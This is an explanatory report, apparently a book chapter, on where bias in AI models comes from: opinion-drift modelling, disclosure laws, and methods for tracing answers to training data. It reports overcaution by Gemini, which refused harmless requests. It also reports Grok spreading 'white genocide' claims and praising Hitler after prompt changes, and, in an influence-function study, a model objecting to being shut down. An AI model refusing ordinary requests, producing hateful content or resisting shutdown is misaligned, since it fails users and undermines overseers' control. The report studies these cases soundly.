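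### From one edited post to public opinion

If many people use the same assistant, a small change to each post could add up. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards the posts they read. Each person gives a weight of $\lambda$ to their original opinion and the rest to other people's posts. The assistant edits every post, keeping a share $m$ of the writer's opinion and replacing the rest with its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually shifts by

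$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{the average change from one round of edits}$$

The shift can grow because people who read edited posts change their minds a little, then write new posts that the assistant edits again. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.1 and the assistant keeps 90% of what they write, the final shift is 4.7 times the first. If they give their original opinion a weight of 0.6, the final shift is 0.6 times the first, so the shift can shrink when people hold more firmly to their original opinions.

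The researchers also simulated how opinions spread on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter accounts, with edits based on those of Google's Gemma 3. When 60% of the simulated users had the model edit all their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial bias. That was the largest result from a range of settings, and the simulation left out news and other outside events. LinkedIn, the best-known site with a button for improving posts, has since withdrawn that feature.

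A separate test by Tsirtsis and colleagues used a setup closer to a deployed product. The social network X has a feature that uses the model Grok to explain posts, and X publishes the instructions Grok receives. The researchers gave Grok the same instructions and 78 real posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice. Grok's explanations supported the post's position 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life.

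The researchers then removed the instructions one at a time. Without the line that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. As with the health-care algorithm, they could trace the bias because they could change one suspected cause and keep everything else the same. The posts date from 2016 and cover only one subject, and nobody measured whether the explanations changed readers' minds.

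### Looking for the effect outside experiments

Two studies have looked for AI's influence on what people do outside experiments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 programs that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a website for data scientists, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of these programs need an arbitrary starting number, called a seed. Programmers have long favored 42, a joke from a comic novel, but its popularity grew much faster after ChatGPT's release. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs with a seed used 42.

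The code also became more alike in its wording, such as the names of variables and the steps for loading data. Burtch found no comparable narrowing in how people approached the problems, though there was a weak sign of it in contests where more of the code appeared to come from AI. He suggests that programmers tell an assistant which method they want but leave details such as the seed to the model. Similarly, a user who doesn't name a country leaves that choice to the model. Kaggle rewards people for standing out, so approaches might converge more in ordinary work.

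Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that AI had influenced forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three are effectively a single forecaster with some noise.

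That figure is weak evidence of a shared flaw. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two people pick random numbers between 0 and 1 as their forecasts, and half of the events happen. Both will tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

although they share nothing. Here 1/4 is the variance of the outcomes and 1/12 is the variance of the random forecasts. A better sign of a common bias is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

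To test whether this bias had reached people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts should when news arrives. After adjusting for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. For every 10 points of difference between the models' forecast and the crowd's earlier one, the crowd moved an extra 0.2 points towards the models, with an uncertainty range of −0.3 to 0.7.

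This null result doesn't rule out an influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, and Spiro estimates that it would have needed about 500 questions to detect one reliably. The second forecast dates from as early as February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long, and the models tested are newer than any that forecasters could have consulted then. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a model, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than all three models' forecasts.

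Spiro also compared errors by subject. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd already tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Five points are too few to establish a pattern, and the resemblance disappeared in the small set of later questions. If the resemblance is real, the models probably learned the bias from what people had written, and a model asked for a second opinion may repeat the forecaster's own mistake.

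## What developers disclose about data and design

A developer can look up which instructions a model received on a given day and who wrote them. Outsiders usually have to guess from the model's answers, so developers' statements are some of the best evidence about where a bias came from. But developers have reputations to protect and may explain themselves only after a scandal.

### Gemini's images of people

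In early February 2024, Google launched a feature in its Gemini app that could create images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users got pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the app apparently refused to draw white people. Google stopped the app from creating images of people on the Thursday of the week the pictures went viral, about three weeks after the launch, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

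The next day, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes on behalf of the company in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But Google made no exception for requests where a range is clearly wrong, such as those for a particular historical setting. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

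Outsiders could have worked out some of this themselves. Matched requests for "a Black teacher" and "a white teacher" would have revealed any difference in refusals. Outsiders could also have guessed that Google added the variety on purpose, since a model is unlikely to learn to draw Black Vikings from its training pictures. But they couldn't have known which part of the system added it. Google might have trained Imagen 2, the underlying image model, to vary the people it draws, or had a language model rewrite the requests, as Urman and colleagues found in newer image generators. Raghavan's word "tuning" could mean either, and he doesn't explain who approved it or why testing missed the problem.

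Google's mistake was to apply one standard to every picture. Variety is a reasonable default for a picture of someone walking a dog, but a picture of a Viking should be historically accurate.

### Grok's changing instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and said its review process "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). It had given a similar explanation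 for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

Before xAI explained the behavior, the best clue to its cause was that it began suddenly. This suggested that someone had just changed the system, but not whether they had changed the prompt or replaced the model. According to SpaceDaily, one of Grok's replies to a user also included the claim that its creators had instructed it to address the subject. That was close to the truth, although xAI denied approving the instruction. But nobody could have relied on a model's account of itself until the company confirmed that the instruction existed.

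xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, change its review process and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first blamed the chatbot for being too compliant with users' requests. A few days later, xAI blamed an update that had accidentally brought back old instructions, as described in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

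This time, xAI gave a specific explanation. Its staff had experimented with removing parts of Grok's instructions and identified three lines as the cause. These were instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Outsiders had suspected the instructions before xAI published its account. The data ethics lecturer Patrick Hall said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged the posts, but only xAI could run the experiment on the system that had failed.

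xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The experiment doesn't support this. Removing a line can show that the behaviour depended on it, but none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a different model might have followed them without praising either Hitler or anyone like him. A fairer test would give the same instructions to several companies' models. If only Grok produced antisemitic posts, its training would be part of the cause.

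The published prompts allowed Tsirtsis and colleagues to trace a bias in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion to a single line in them. However, readers can't check that the published prompt is the one Grok receives, and in July Grok was given instructions that xAI had not intended.

These incidents are probably not typical of how bias arises. Users noticed them because the answers were absurd, and xAI could reverse its changes within a day because it had changed the model's instructions. An unstated assumption that American family law applies attracts no such attention, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it. Public explanations therefore probably over-represent biases that are easy to notice and fix.

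### What companies publish routinely

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, is the most systematic record of what companies disclose when no scandal forces them to. The average score out of 100 was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 criteria were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged. Much of the earlier rise came from a new procedure that let companies publish new information in reports written for the index. But companies also cooperated less in 2025, when 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

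Companies have scored poorly on training data in every edition. The table shows the share of criteria that selected companies met in 2025 on how they acquire data, what the data contains, and how they want their models to behave.

| Company | Data acquisition (12 criteria) | Data properties (5 criteria) | Model behaviour policy (4 criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 75% |
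| Meta | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 15% | 67% |

One of the five criteria for data properties is whether a company discloses the mix of languages in its data, information that would especially help someone investigating a cultural default. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each met only the criterion on data size, and eight other companies met none of the five. So at most two of the 13 companies, IBM and the business software company Writer, disclosed the languages.

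The 12 criteria for data acquisition cover disclosure of details such as the sources of human-written data, the instructions its writers received, where they live and how much they earn. OpenAI met one and xAI met none. Instructions to writers and annotators could help explain a bias such as the models' reluctance to mock the Thai king. They might show, for example, that a company told annotators to prefer cautious answers whenever a user could face arrest.

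Companies disclose much more about how they want their models to behave. A published policy can help outsiders tell an intended bias from an accidental one. If a company's policy calls for neutrality on abortion and its model takes sides, something has gone wrong, but the policy doesn't show at which stage.

Developers usually release a new model with a system card or model card, a document that describes its tests and safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally omit essential information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Their index covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so it may not reflect what the companies publish about newer ones. Some system and model cards contain a paragraph or two about training data, according to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) in *How Big AI Developers are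 Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* describes a shift towards sharing information privately, which would leave the public knowing less than regulators and business partners.

### Disclosure rules in the European Union and California

Two laws now require developers to publish something about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to post a "sufficiently detailed summary" of this data on their websites, using a template from the European Commission. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.

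By March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They graded five summaries from other developers, and all but the one for Microsoft's Phi passed. The summary for Apertus, a model from a public Swiss project, got the highest marks throughout. Much smaller teams had complied, which suggests that the leading companies were waiting for enforcement to begin.

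California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022 to disclose 12 kinds of information, including the sources of the data, how they cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material (Goodwin, *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data, but after industry objections the legislature weakened this to "a high-level summary" (Shen, Liu and colleagues, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026). The law doesn't define "high-level" (Crowell & Moring, *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, 2025).

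The first disclosures were correspondingly vague. OpenAI listed publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services. Anthropic's disclosure was the most detailed of the three and included some information about how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues consider none of the three specific enough to change how companies use data. In October 2026, after EU enforcement had begun, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) still called early compliance with the two laws "broad and vague at best".

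EU fines for breaking transparency rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, while the likely penalty in California is up to $2,500 per violation, according to Shen and colleagues. California's AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. A private person can sue only if the failure to disclose caused them a financial loss, which would be hard to prove for someone who only got a biased answer.

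xAI has challenged the California law in court. A federal judge refused to block enforcement on March 4, 2026, finding that the company had not shown it was likely to win, as PPC Land (2026) reported. xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision on November 18, and the court had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The law remains in force in the meantime.

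### Whether a summary could explain a cultural default

A California legislative committee saw data transparency partly as a way to reduce bias. Suppose a model asked in Japanese about the drinking age answers 21, the American age, and its developer has published a far better summary of its training data than any leading company has, listing every dataset, every large website and the share of text in each language. If the summary shows very little Japanese text, a lack of local information becomes a plausible explanation, but if it shows plenty, the cause may lie elsewhere. The summary would be useful, but it would not identify the source of the error.

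One reason is that the share of documents a developer collects isn't the share that the model learns from. Suppose 5% of the documents are Japanese and the developer repeats each of them four times during training. Their effective share is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.05}{4 \times 0.05 + 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

A summary that reports only the original 5% would understate the Japanese influence on the model. Developers can also use the training algorithm to give some examples more or less weight, and Shen and colleagues say no disclosure rule covers this. They conclude that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

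A list of websites can also fail to show where the text originally came from. For example, most of the copied Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found was not on known government or news sites.

The cause of a bias may lie outside the pre-training data. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a larger American bias after post-training in every model family they compared. If a developer copied that bias from another company's model, a summary that mentioned "synthetic data" would be of little help unless it also named the model. A bias that comes from the system prompt would not appear in any summary of training data. Grok's answers changed between July 7 and July 8, 2025, but a summary of its training data could have been identical on both days.

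Shen and colleagues propose matching the type of disclosure to its purpose. Descriptions of the data are enough to show that a developer used varied sources. People need a yes-or-no lookup service to find out whether a particular document is in the data. An auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represents a population.

The sample size an auditor needs depends on the question. With 10,000 random documents, an auditor could estimate the share of Japanese text to within about one percentage point. But if only one document in a million concerns Japanese drinking laws, a sample of that size has a 1% chance of including any. The auditor would need about three million documents for a 95% chance. A sample is useful for checking a broad imbalance, but checking a specific default requires searching the full data.

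Even full access would not show why a developer made its decisions. Orr points out that companies don't explain how their web crawlers choose which pages to collect, and that crawlers can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites. He wants disclosure to cover how developers build datasets and why. A short summary of Olmo 3's data, for example, might mention that the team filtered its example answers but not that the filter targeted "Chinese political values".

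A developer's summary of its training data may also be inaccurate. AI disclosure laws borrow from food labels, but when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to Shen and colleagues. It later abandoned such testing. Training data is harder to check than food, because a model can learn from a document without ever repeating it. Developers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their data before training and later prove that they used nothing else. This would prevent them from hiding a dataset, but it would not show that the data is balanced.

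### Reasons for secrecy

Developers most often argue against disclosure on the grounds that it would help competitors. xAI complains that the California law gives rivals a "roadmap" to its methods. This argument has some merit, because the Olmo team had to train many small models to find a good mixture of data, and a competitor who knew the mixture could skip that work. But the published summaries are too vague to help rivals much. xAI also argues that the law doesn't make clear how the information would help consumers. This argument is stronger, because such vague summaries probably don't help consumers much either.

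California's attorney general replies that the disclosed facts help people choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, adds that companies should not decide what the public learns about their products. A person choosing a model for use in Japan could benefit from knowing how much Japanese text it learned from, but California's current summaries don't have to include that figure.

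Copyright is probably a stronger motive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit over its training data, and a detailed list of sources could help other copyright holders sue. Shen and colleagues think a company might rationally prefer a small fine for poor disclosure to a large copyright claim. This explains the secrecy but doesn't justify it, because the public has no interest in protecting a company from valid claims. The copyright motive also applies much less to some information that would help explain bias. A company could publish the mix of languages in its training data, its filtering rules and its instructions to annotators without naming any books.

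Privacy is a better reason not to publish everything. Training data can include personal information, for example in users' conversations. But researchers studying a legal default could learn a lot from counts of documents by language, country and subject, which needn't identify anyone. For questions that require the text itself, a developer could give researchers access under a contract, as pymetrics did with its hiring records.

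Some companies also cite security as a reason for secrecy. For training data, the main worry would be that a government that knew exactly which pages pass a filter could write propaganda to match. This is a reason to be careful with the details of filters, but secrecy offers limited protection. Chinese state-scripted text is already widespread in public web data, and putting it there didn't require knowledge of any developer's filter.

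Fully open models such as Olmo 3 show how much a developer can publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes another fully open model, for which a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code. Such openness is rare even among developers who publish weights. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the information about training data that a standard definition of open source requires.

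Olmo and Apertus come from a non-profit institute and a public project, which have less to lose than OpenAI from helping competitors. IBM, a commercial company, is a better comparison, and it met every criterion on data in the 2025 index. Its customers may be part of the reason. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as high on data, computing power and methods as the other nine did on average. A bank can refuse to buy a model until the developer answers its questions, but someone using a free chatbot has much less influence.

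## Methods for tracing a model's answer back to its training data

Even if a developer published every document it used, an investigator would still have to find out which of them caused a particular answer. Suppose a model answers 21 when someone asks in Japanese about the drinking age. Attribution to data asks what the model would have answered if some set of documents had been missing from its training. If $D$ is all the training data, $S$ is the set in question and $f$ is a measure of the answer, such as the probability of 21, then

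$$\text{effect}(S) = f(D) - f(D \setminus S)$$

where $f(D \setminus S)$ comes from a model trained on everything except $S$. This definition is counterfactual, so a document's subject doesn't settle the matter. A page about American drinking laws may have no effect on the answer, and a page that never mentions alcohol may have some.

### Retraining on changed data

The direct way to measure the effect is to retrain the model without $S$. Olmo 3's pre-training mixture contains 3.87 billion documents, so testing them one at a time would take 3.87 billion training runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) to check its attributions by retraining, even though its models were trained on at most about 100 million tokens. Olmo 3's mixture is 59,000 times that size.

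Retraining results are also hard to interpret, because two training runs on the same data produce different models. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' overall preference for stereotypes varied by 3.9 percentage points, but their preference for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. If a researcher removed one website, retrained once and saw the physical appearance score fall by 10 points, they couldn't tell whether removing the website had contributed to the drop.

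Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made retraining practical by repeating only a short part of it. They took an intermediate version of an OLMo 2 model, edited the documents that came next in training, trained for 150 to 500 steps and compared the result with the original. They repeated each run several times because even identical runs gave different results.

In one experiment, they found documents that mention occupations about which the model was biased, and swapped the stereotyped pronouns, such as "he" for a mostly male occupation. Like Sivakumar and colleagues, they tested for bias by having the model match a pronoun to one of two occupations. After the swap, the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences narrowed in both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. This is unusually direct evidence that particular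 text contributes to a social bias. But swapping a pronoun adds text that contradicts the stereotype as well as removing text that supports it, so the experiment doesn't show what deletion alone would do. The experiment also took place early in pre-training, and later documents could restore the bias.

In a companion experiment on facts, the researchers did replace documents. To stop a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they replaced those that mention both names. This changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents and reduced learning, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a simple guess, so the most obvious sources were only part of the cause. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the data.

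### Influence functions

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate a document's effect on a model without retraining it. Each document $z$ has a gradient, $\nabla L(z)$, which gives the change in the model's error on $z$ for a small increase in each parameter. Training ideally ends where the average error over all $n$ documents is as low as possible, and at that point the gradients average to zero. Removing $z$ takes its contribution, $\nabla L(z)/n$, out of that average, so the remaining gradients no longer cancel out.

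The parameters then shift until the remaining pulls balance again. How far they shift depends on the Hessian $H$, a matrix that describes how sharply the average error curves. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the parameters in place, so one document makes little difference. This is why the formula for the shift contains the inverse of $H$:

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

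The last ingredient is the gradient of the answer, $\nabla f$, which gives the change in the answer for a small increase in each parameter. Multiplying it by the shift gives the change in the answer when $z$ disappears. The effect of having $z$ in the data is the opposite of that change:

$$\text{effect}(z) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Consider a toy model that learns the drinking age from three pages, two that give 21 and one that gives 20. Its only parameter is the log-odds of answering 21, and training sets the probability of that answer to $p = 2/3$. In this model, $\nabla f$ and $H$ both equal $p(1-p) = 2/9$. For the page that gives 20, $\nabla L$ is $p - 0 = 2/3$, so

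$$\text{effect} \approx -\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{9} \times \frac{9}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} = -\frac{2}{9}$$

The page lowers the probability of 21 by about 0.22. For each page that gives 21, $\nabla L$ is $p - 1 = -1/3$ and the effect is $+1/9$. Retraining such a small model is easy, so we can check these estimates:

| Pages removed | Estimated probability of 21 | Probability after retraining |
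|---|---|---|
| The page that gives 20 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| One page that gives 21 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Both pages that give 21 (adding their effects) | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The estimates have the right direction but the wrong size, because losing a third of the data is a large change. As the number of pages grows, the error shrinks for single pages but not for the last row.

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers replace it with a simpler approximation or leave it out. The derivation also assumes that the model has been trained to the lowest possible error, which developers rarely do. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) notes that for models trained less fully, the estimates are sometimes poor predictions of the results of retraining.

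Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of 300 million. In one test, they traced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words such as "existing" with the answer, and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they have to leave. This passage looks much more like an explanation, but the researchers warned that influence functions poorly match the effect of actually retraining a model. They also searched only part of the pre-training data and left out fine-tuning, which can add other biases.

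The method requires the model's weights, its training data and a lot of computation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to two Cohere models, the larger with 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pre-training data for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pre-training itself, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents for 80 questions. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there, and each document had much less influence. The models seemed to learn a general procedure from many documents instead of copying an answer from one.

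### Do the estimates identify the right data?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested this with data whose effect they already knew. They removed every sentence they could find with a given property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself", and trained small models with and without those sentences. For the test questions that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

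The best influence method scored 86% on one kind of grammar but only 30% on reflexive pronouns, where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. On facts, no influence method scored above 35%. When one method was applied to models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences that don't count toward a method's score may still be relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn when to write "himself". But a legal default such as a drinking age is more like a capital city than a rule of grammar, so these results are discouraging for anyone who wants to trace one.

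For some kinds of grammar, the methods worked only when they compared a sentence's influence on the right answer with its influence on a wrong one. An investigator could likewise rank pages by how much more they push the model toward answering 21 than 20. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. This is a real danger if a company and its critics disagree about which publisher's text is to blame.

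A ranking is most useful if changing the top-ranked documents changes the model, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as harmful medical advice or objectionable opinions. They then removed the examples ranked highest by influence and retrained. This substantially reduced traits such as "evil", as scored by another model, in every setting they tested.

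Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using fine-tuning data with no planted examples. They wanted to change how often four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the 2.5% of examples that the ranking identified as discouraging this had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples worked much better, and better than rewriting random examples. The ranking had therefore found useful examples, but deleting them was a poor way to change the models' behavior.

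The two results are compatible if the planted examples were the main cause of the traits in the first study, while in the second many of the remaining examples taught the same habit as the deleted ones. Accidental bias is probably more like the second case. *f-INE* (2025), which tries to account for randomness in training, tested a political bias, but this was also planted, by adding 50 slanted examples about a figure such as Joe Biden to a clean dataset. None of these studies used influence scores to find the pre-training documents behind an accidental political or cultural bias, then removed those documents and retrained the model.

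### Matching a model's wording

A much faster approach is to search the training data for the exact words of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that does this for OLMo models. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data, including post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

The tool is fast because the training data is sorted in advance. Its index lists every position in the training text, ordered alphabetically by the words that follow, like a dictionary in which every word of every document starts an entry. To find the longest match for a phrase, the tool only has to look up where the phrase would fall in the index and check the neighbouring entries. It keeps the longest and rarest matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by how close they are in topic to the conversation. The service runs on one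 ordinary server with 40 terabytes of fast storage. It needs the answer and the full training data but not the model's weights.

Liu and colleagues validated the tool by having a person, and later GPT-4o, rate the documents' relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. In the final version, the first document for each answer scored 1.82 on average. These scores measure relevance to the topic, and the researchers warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the answer. A phrase about Seattle's Space Needle may appear in ten documents, but the model might have produced it even if none of them had been in its training data.

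Exact matching is especially weak for bias because a default may not have distinctive wording. The number 21 appears in many documents, and if the model learned the American age from English pages, a search for the model's Japanese sentence would miss those pages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements in several languages. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision's share is low partly because decisions are short, but the tool still found little text that could explain why the model chose one side.

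Without the training data, outsiders can only test for memorized phrases, as Waight and colleagues did.

### Looking for cultural defaults inside the network

Other researchers examine a model's internal states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. This requires access to the model's weights but not its training data. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (*Entangled in Representations*, 2025) asked a model questions such as where people in Greece like to go on holiday. While it answered, they copied its internal state into a second prompt, which made the model list related ideas. For Greece, the list included Santorini and Mount Olympus but also Istanbul.

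The researchers then calculated a "cultural flattening" score for pairs of countries, which adds up how distinctive each idea is of one country, counting only ideas that also come up unusually often for the other. The results suggested that Western cultures dominate the models' internal knowledge. To test this in the models' answers, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were correct for other countries. A model asked about a popular family game in China might choose Monopoly or the Korean game yutnori. When models made mistakes, they tended to choose the culturally biased options. The bias seemed weaker for cultures with little text online, but probably only because the models knew little about them. The study covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

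A probe like this shows what a model associates with a country, but not whether the association affects its answers. Yahia and colleagues tested that for stereotypes with a method called causal tracing. They began with a model's preference for the stereotyped sentence in pairs like the one about lazy and diligent Italians. They then blurred the word for the group with random noise, which weakened the preference, and restored the original internal state at one point in the network. The recovery is

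$$\frac{\text{restored} - \text{blurred}}{\text{original} - \text{blurred}}$$

If the preference is 0.10 originally, 0.02 after blurring and 0.08 after restoring one state, the recovery is 0.75, which means that state carries much of the stereotype. Internal states from a base model worked almost as well in the assistant built from it as the assistant's own states did, and the assistant's states worked almost as well in the base model. This suggests that post-training kept the base model's stereotypes in much the same form. The experiment covered models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

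Causal tracing finds causes inside the network but doesn't link them to the training data. Kowal and colleagues made that link by finding a direction in the model's internal states that represents a trait, then using influence functions to estimate which training examples strengthen it. The search therefore doesn't depend on the wording of one answer. It takes about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, as long as ordinary influence functions. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the direction takes one minute and often works about as well. Researchers could try the same method with a direction for "assumes the user is American", if they can find one.

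### Causes spread over millions of documents

All these methods are easiest to interpret when a few documents are responsible for an answer, which may be unusual. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages. In Ceron and colleagues' sample of Olmo 3's main pre-training documents, 3.84% were left-leaning. If that share held for the whole mixture, it would contain about 150 million left-leaning documents, and a list of the top 500 would cover 0.0003% of them.

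Suppose the toy model had learned from three million pages instead of three, with two million giving 21. Each of those two million would raise the probability of 21 by about one ten-millionth. Removing the top 500 would lower it by 0.006 percentage points, far less than the random variation between training runs, and lowering it by one percentage point would take about 87,000 pages. The two million pages would all have the same score, so their ranking would be arbitrary. In practice, irrelevant details can decide the order. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", probably because their scoring method gives extra weight to a name in a very short text.

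Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem. The estimate for removing all two million pages is still 0.44, as it was with three pages, although the true probability is 0. Each page seems dispensable because similar pages would remain without it. Adding up scores can also overestimate an effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that adding two near-duplicates to the data has about the same effect as adding one, so summing their scores counts the effect twice. The paper proposes a correction for each pair of examples, but 150 million documents form about 11 quadrillion pairs.

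Some cultural defaults may not come from any particular documents that a tracing method could rank. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, asked OLMo-7B what a neighbor from each of 110 cultures was probably eating or wearing. They then searched its training data for documents that link each item to the culture. Only 4% of the food answers and 1% of the clothing answers were items with a strong link, such as miso soup for Japan. Most were generic items such as chicken or a T-shirt. Almost all the generic clothing words were at least 1,000 times as common in the data as the culturally specific ones, so their frequency probably explains the answers. If so, no particular document is the source, but the researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the data.

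For causes like these, it makes more sense to remove or add whole categories of text. Yahia and colleagues did this by comparing models with different training data, but even the effects of whole categories don't simply add up. On one test, a model trained only on the Dolma corpus preferred the stereotype 61.0% of the time, and one trained only on the DCLM corpus did so 61.9%. A model trained on a mixture that was three-quarters DCLM scored 63.5%. Chance could explain some of these small differences, but if they are real, neither corpus alone can account for the mixture's score.

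## Audits of models and of the systems built on them

An auditor can find out whether a product is biased without knowing which documents caused the bias. If a screening tool rejects a CV under one name and accepts the same CV under another, that is evidence of bias, even if the auditor knows nothing about the tool's weights or training data. An audit that uses only a system's inputs and outputs is called a black-box audit.

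### The arithmetic of a paired test

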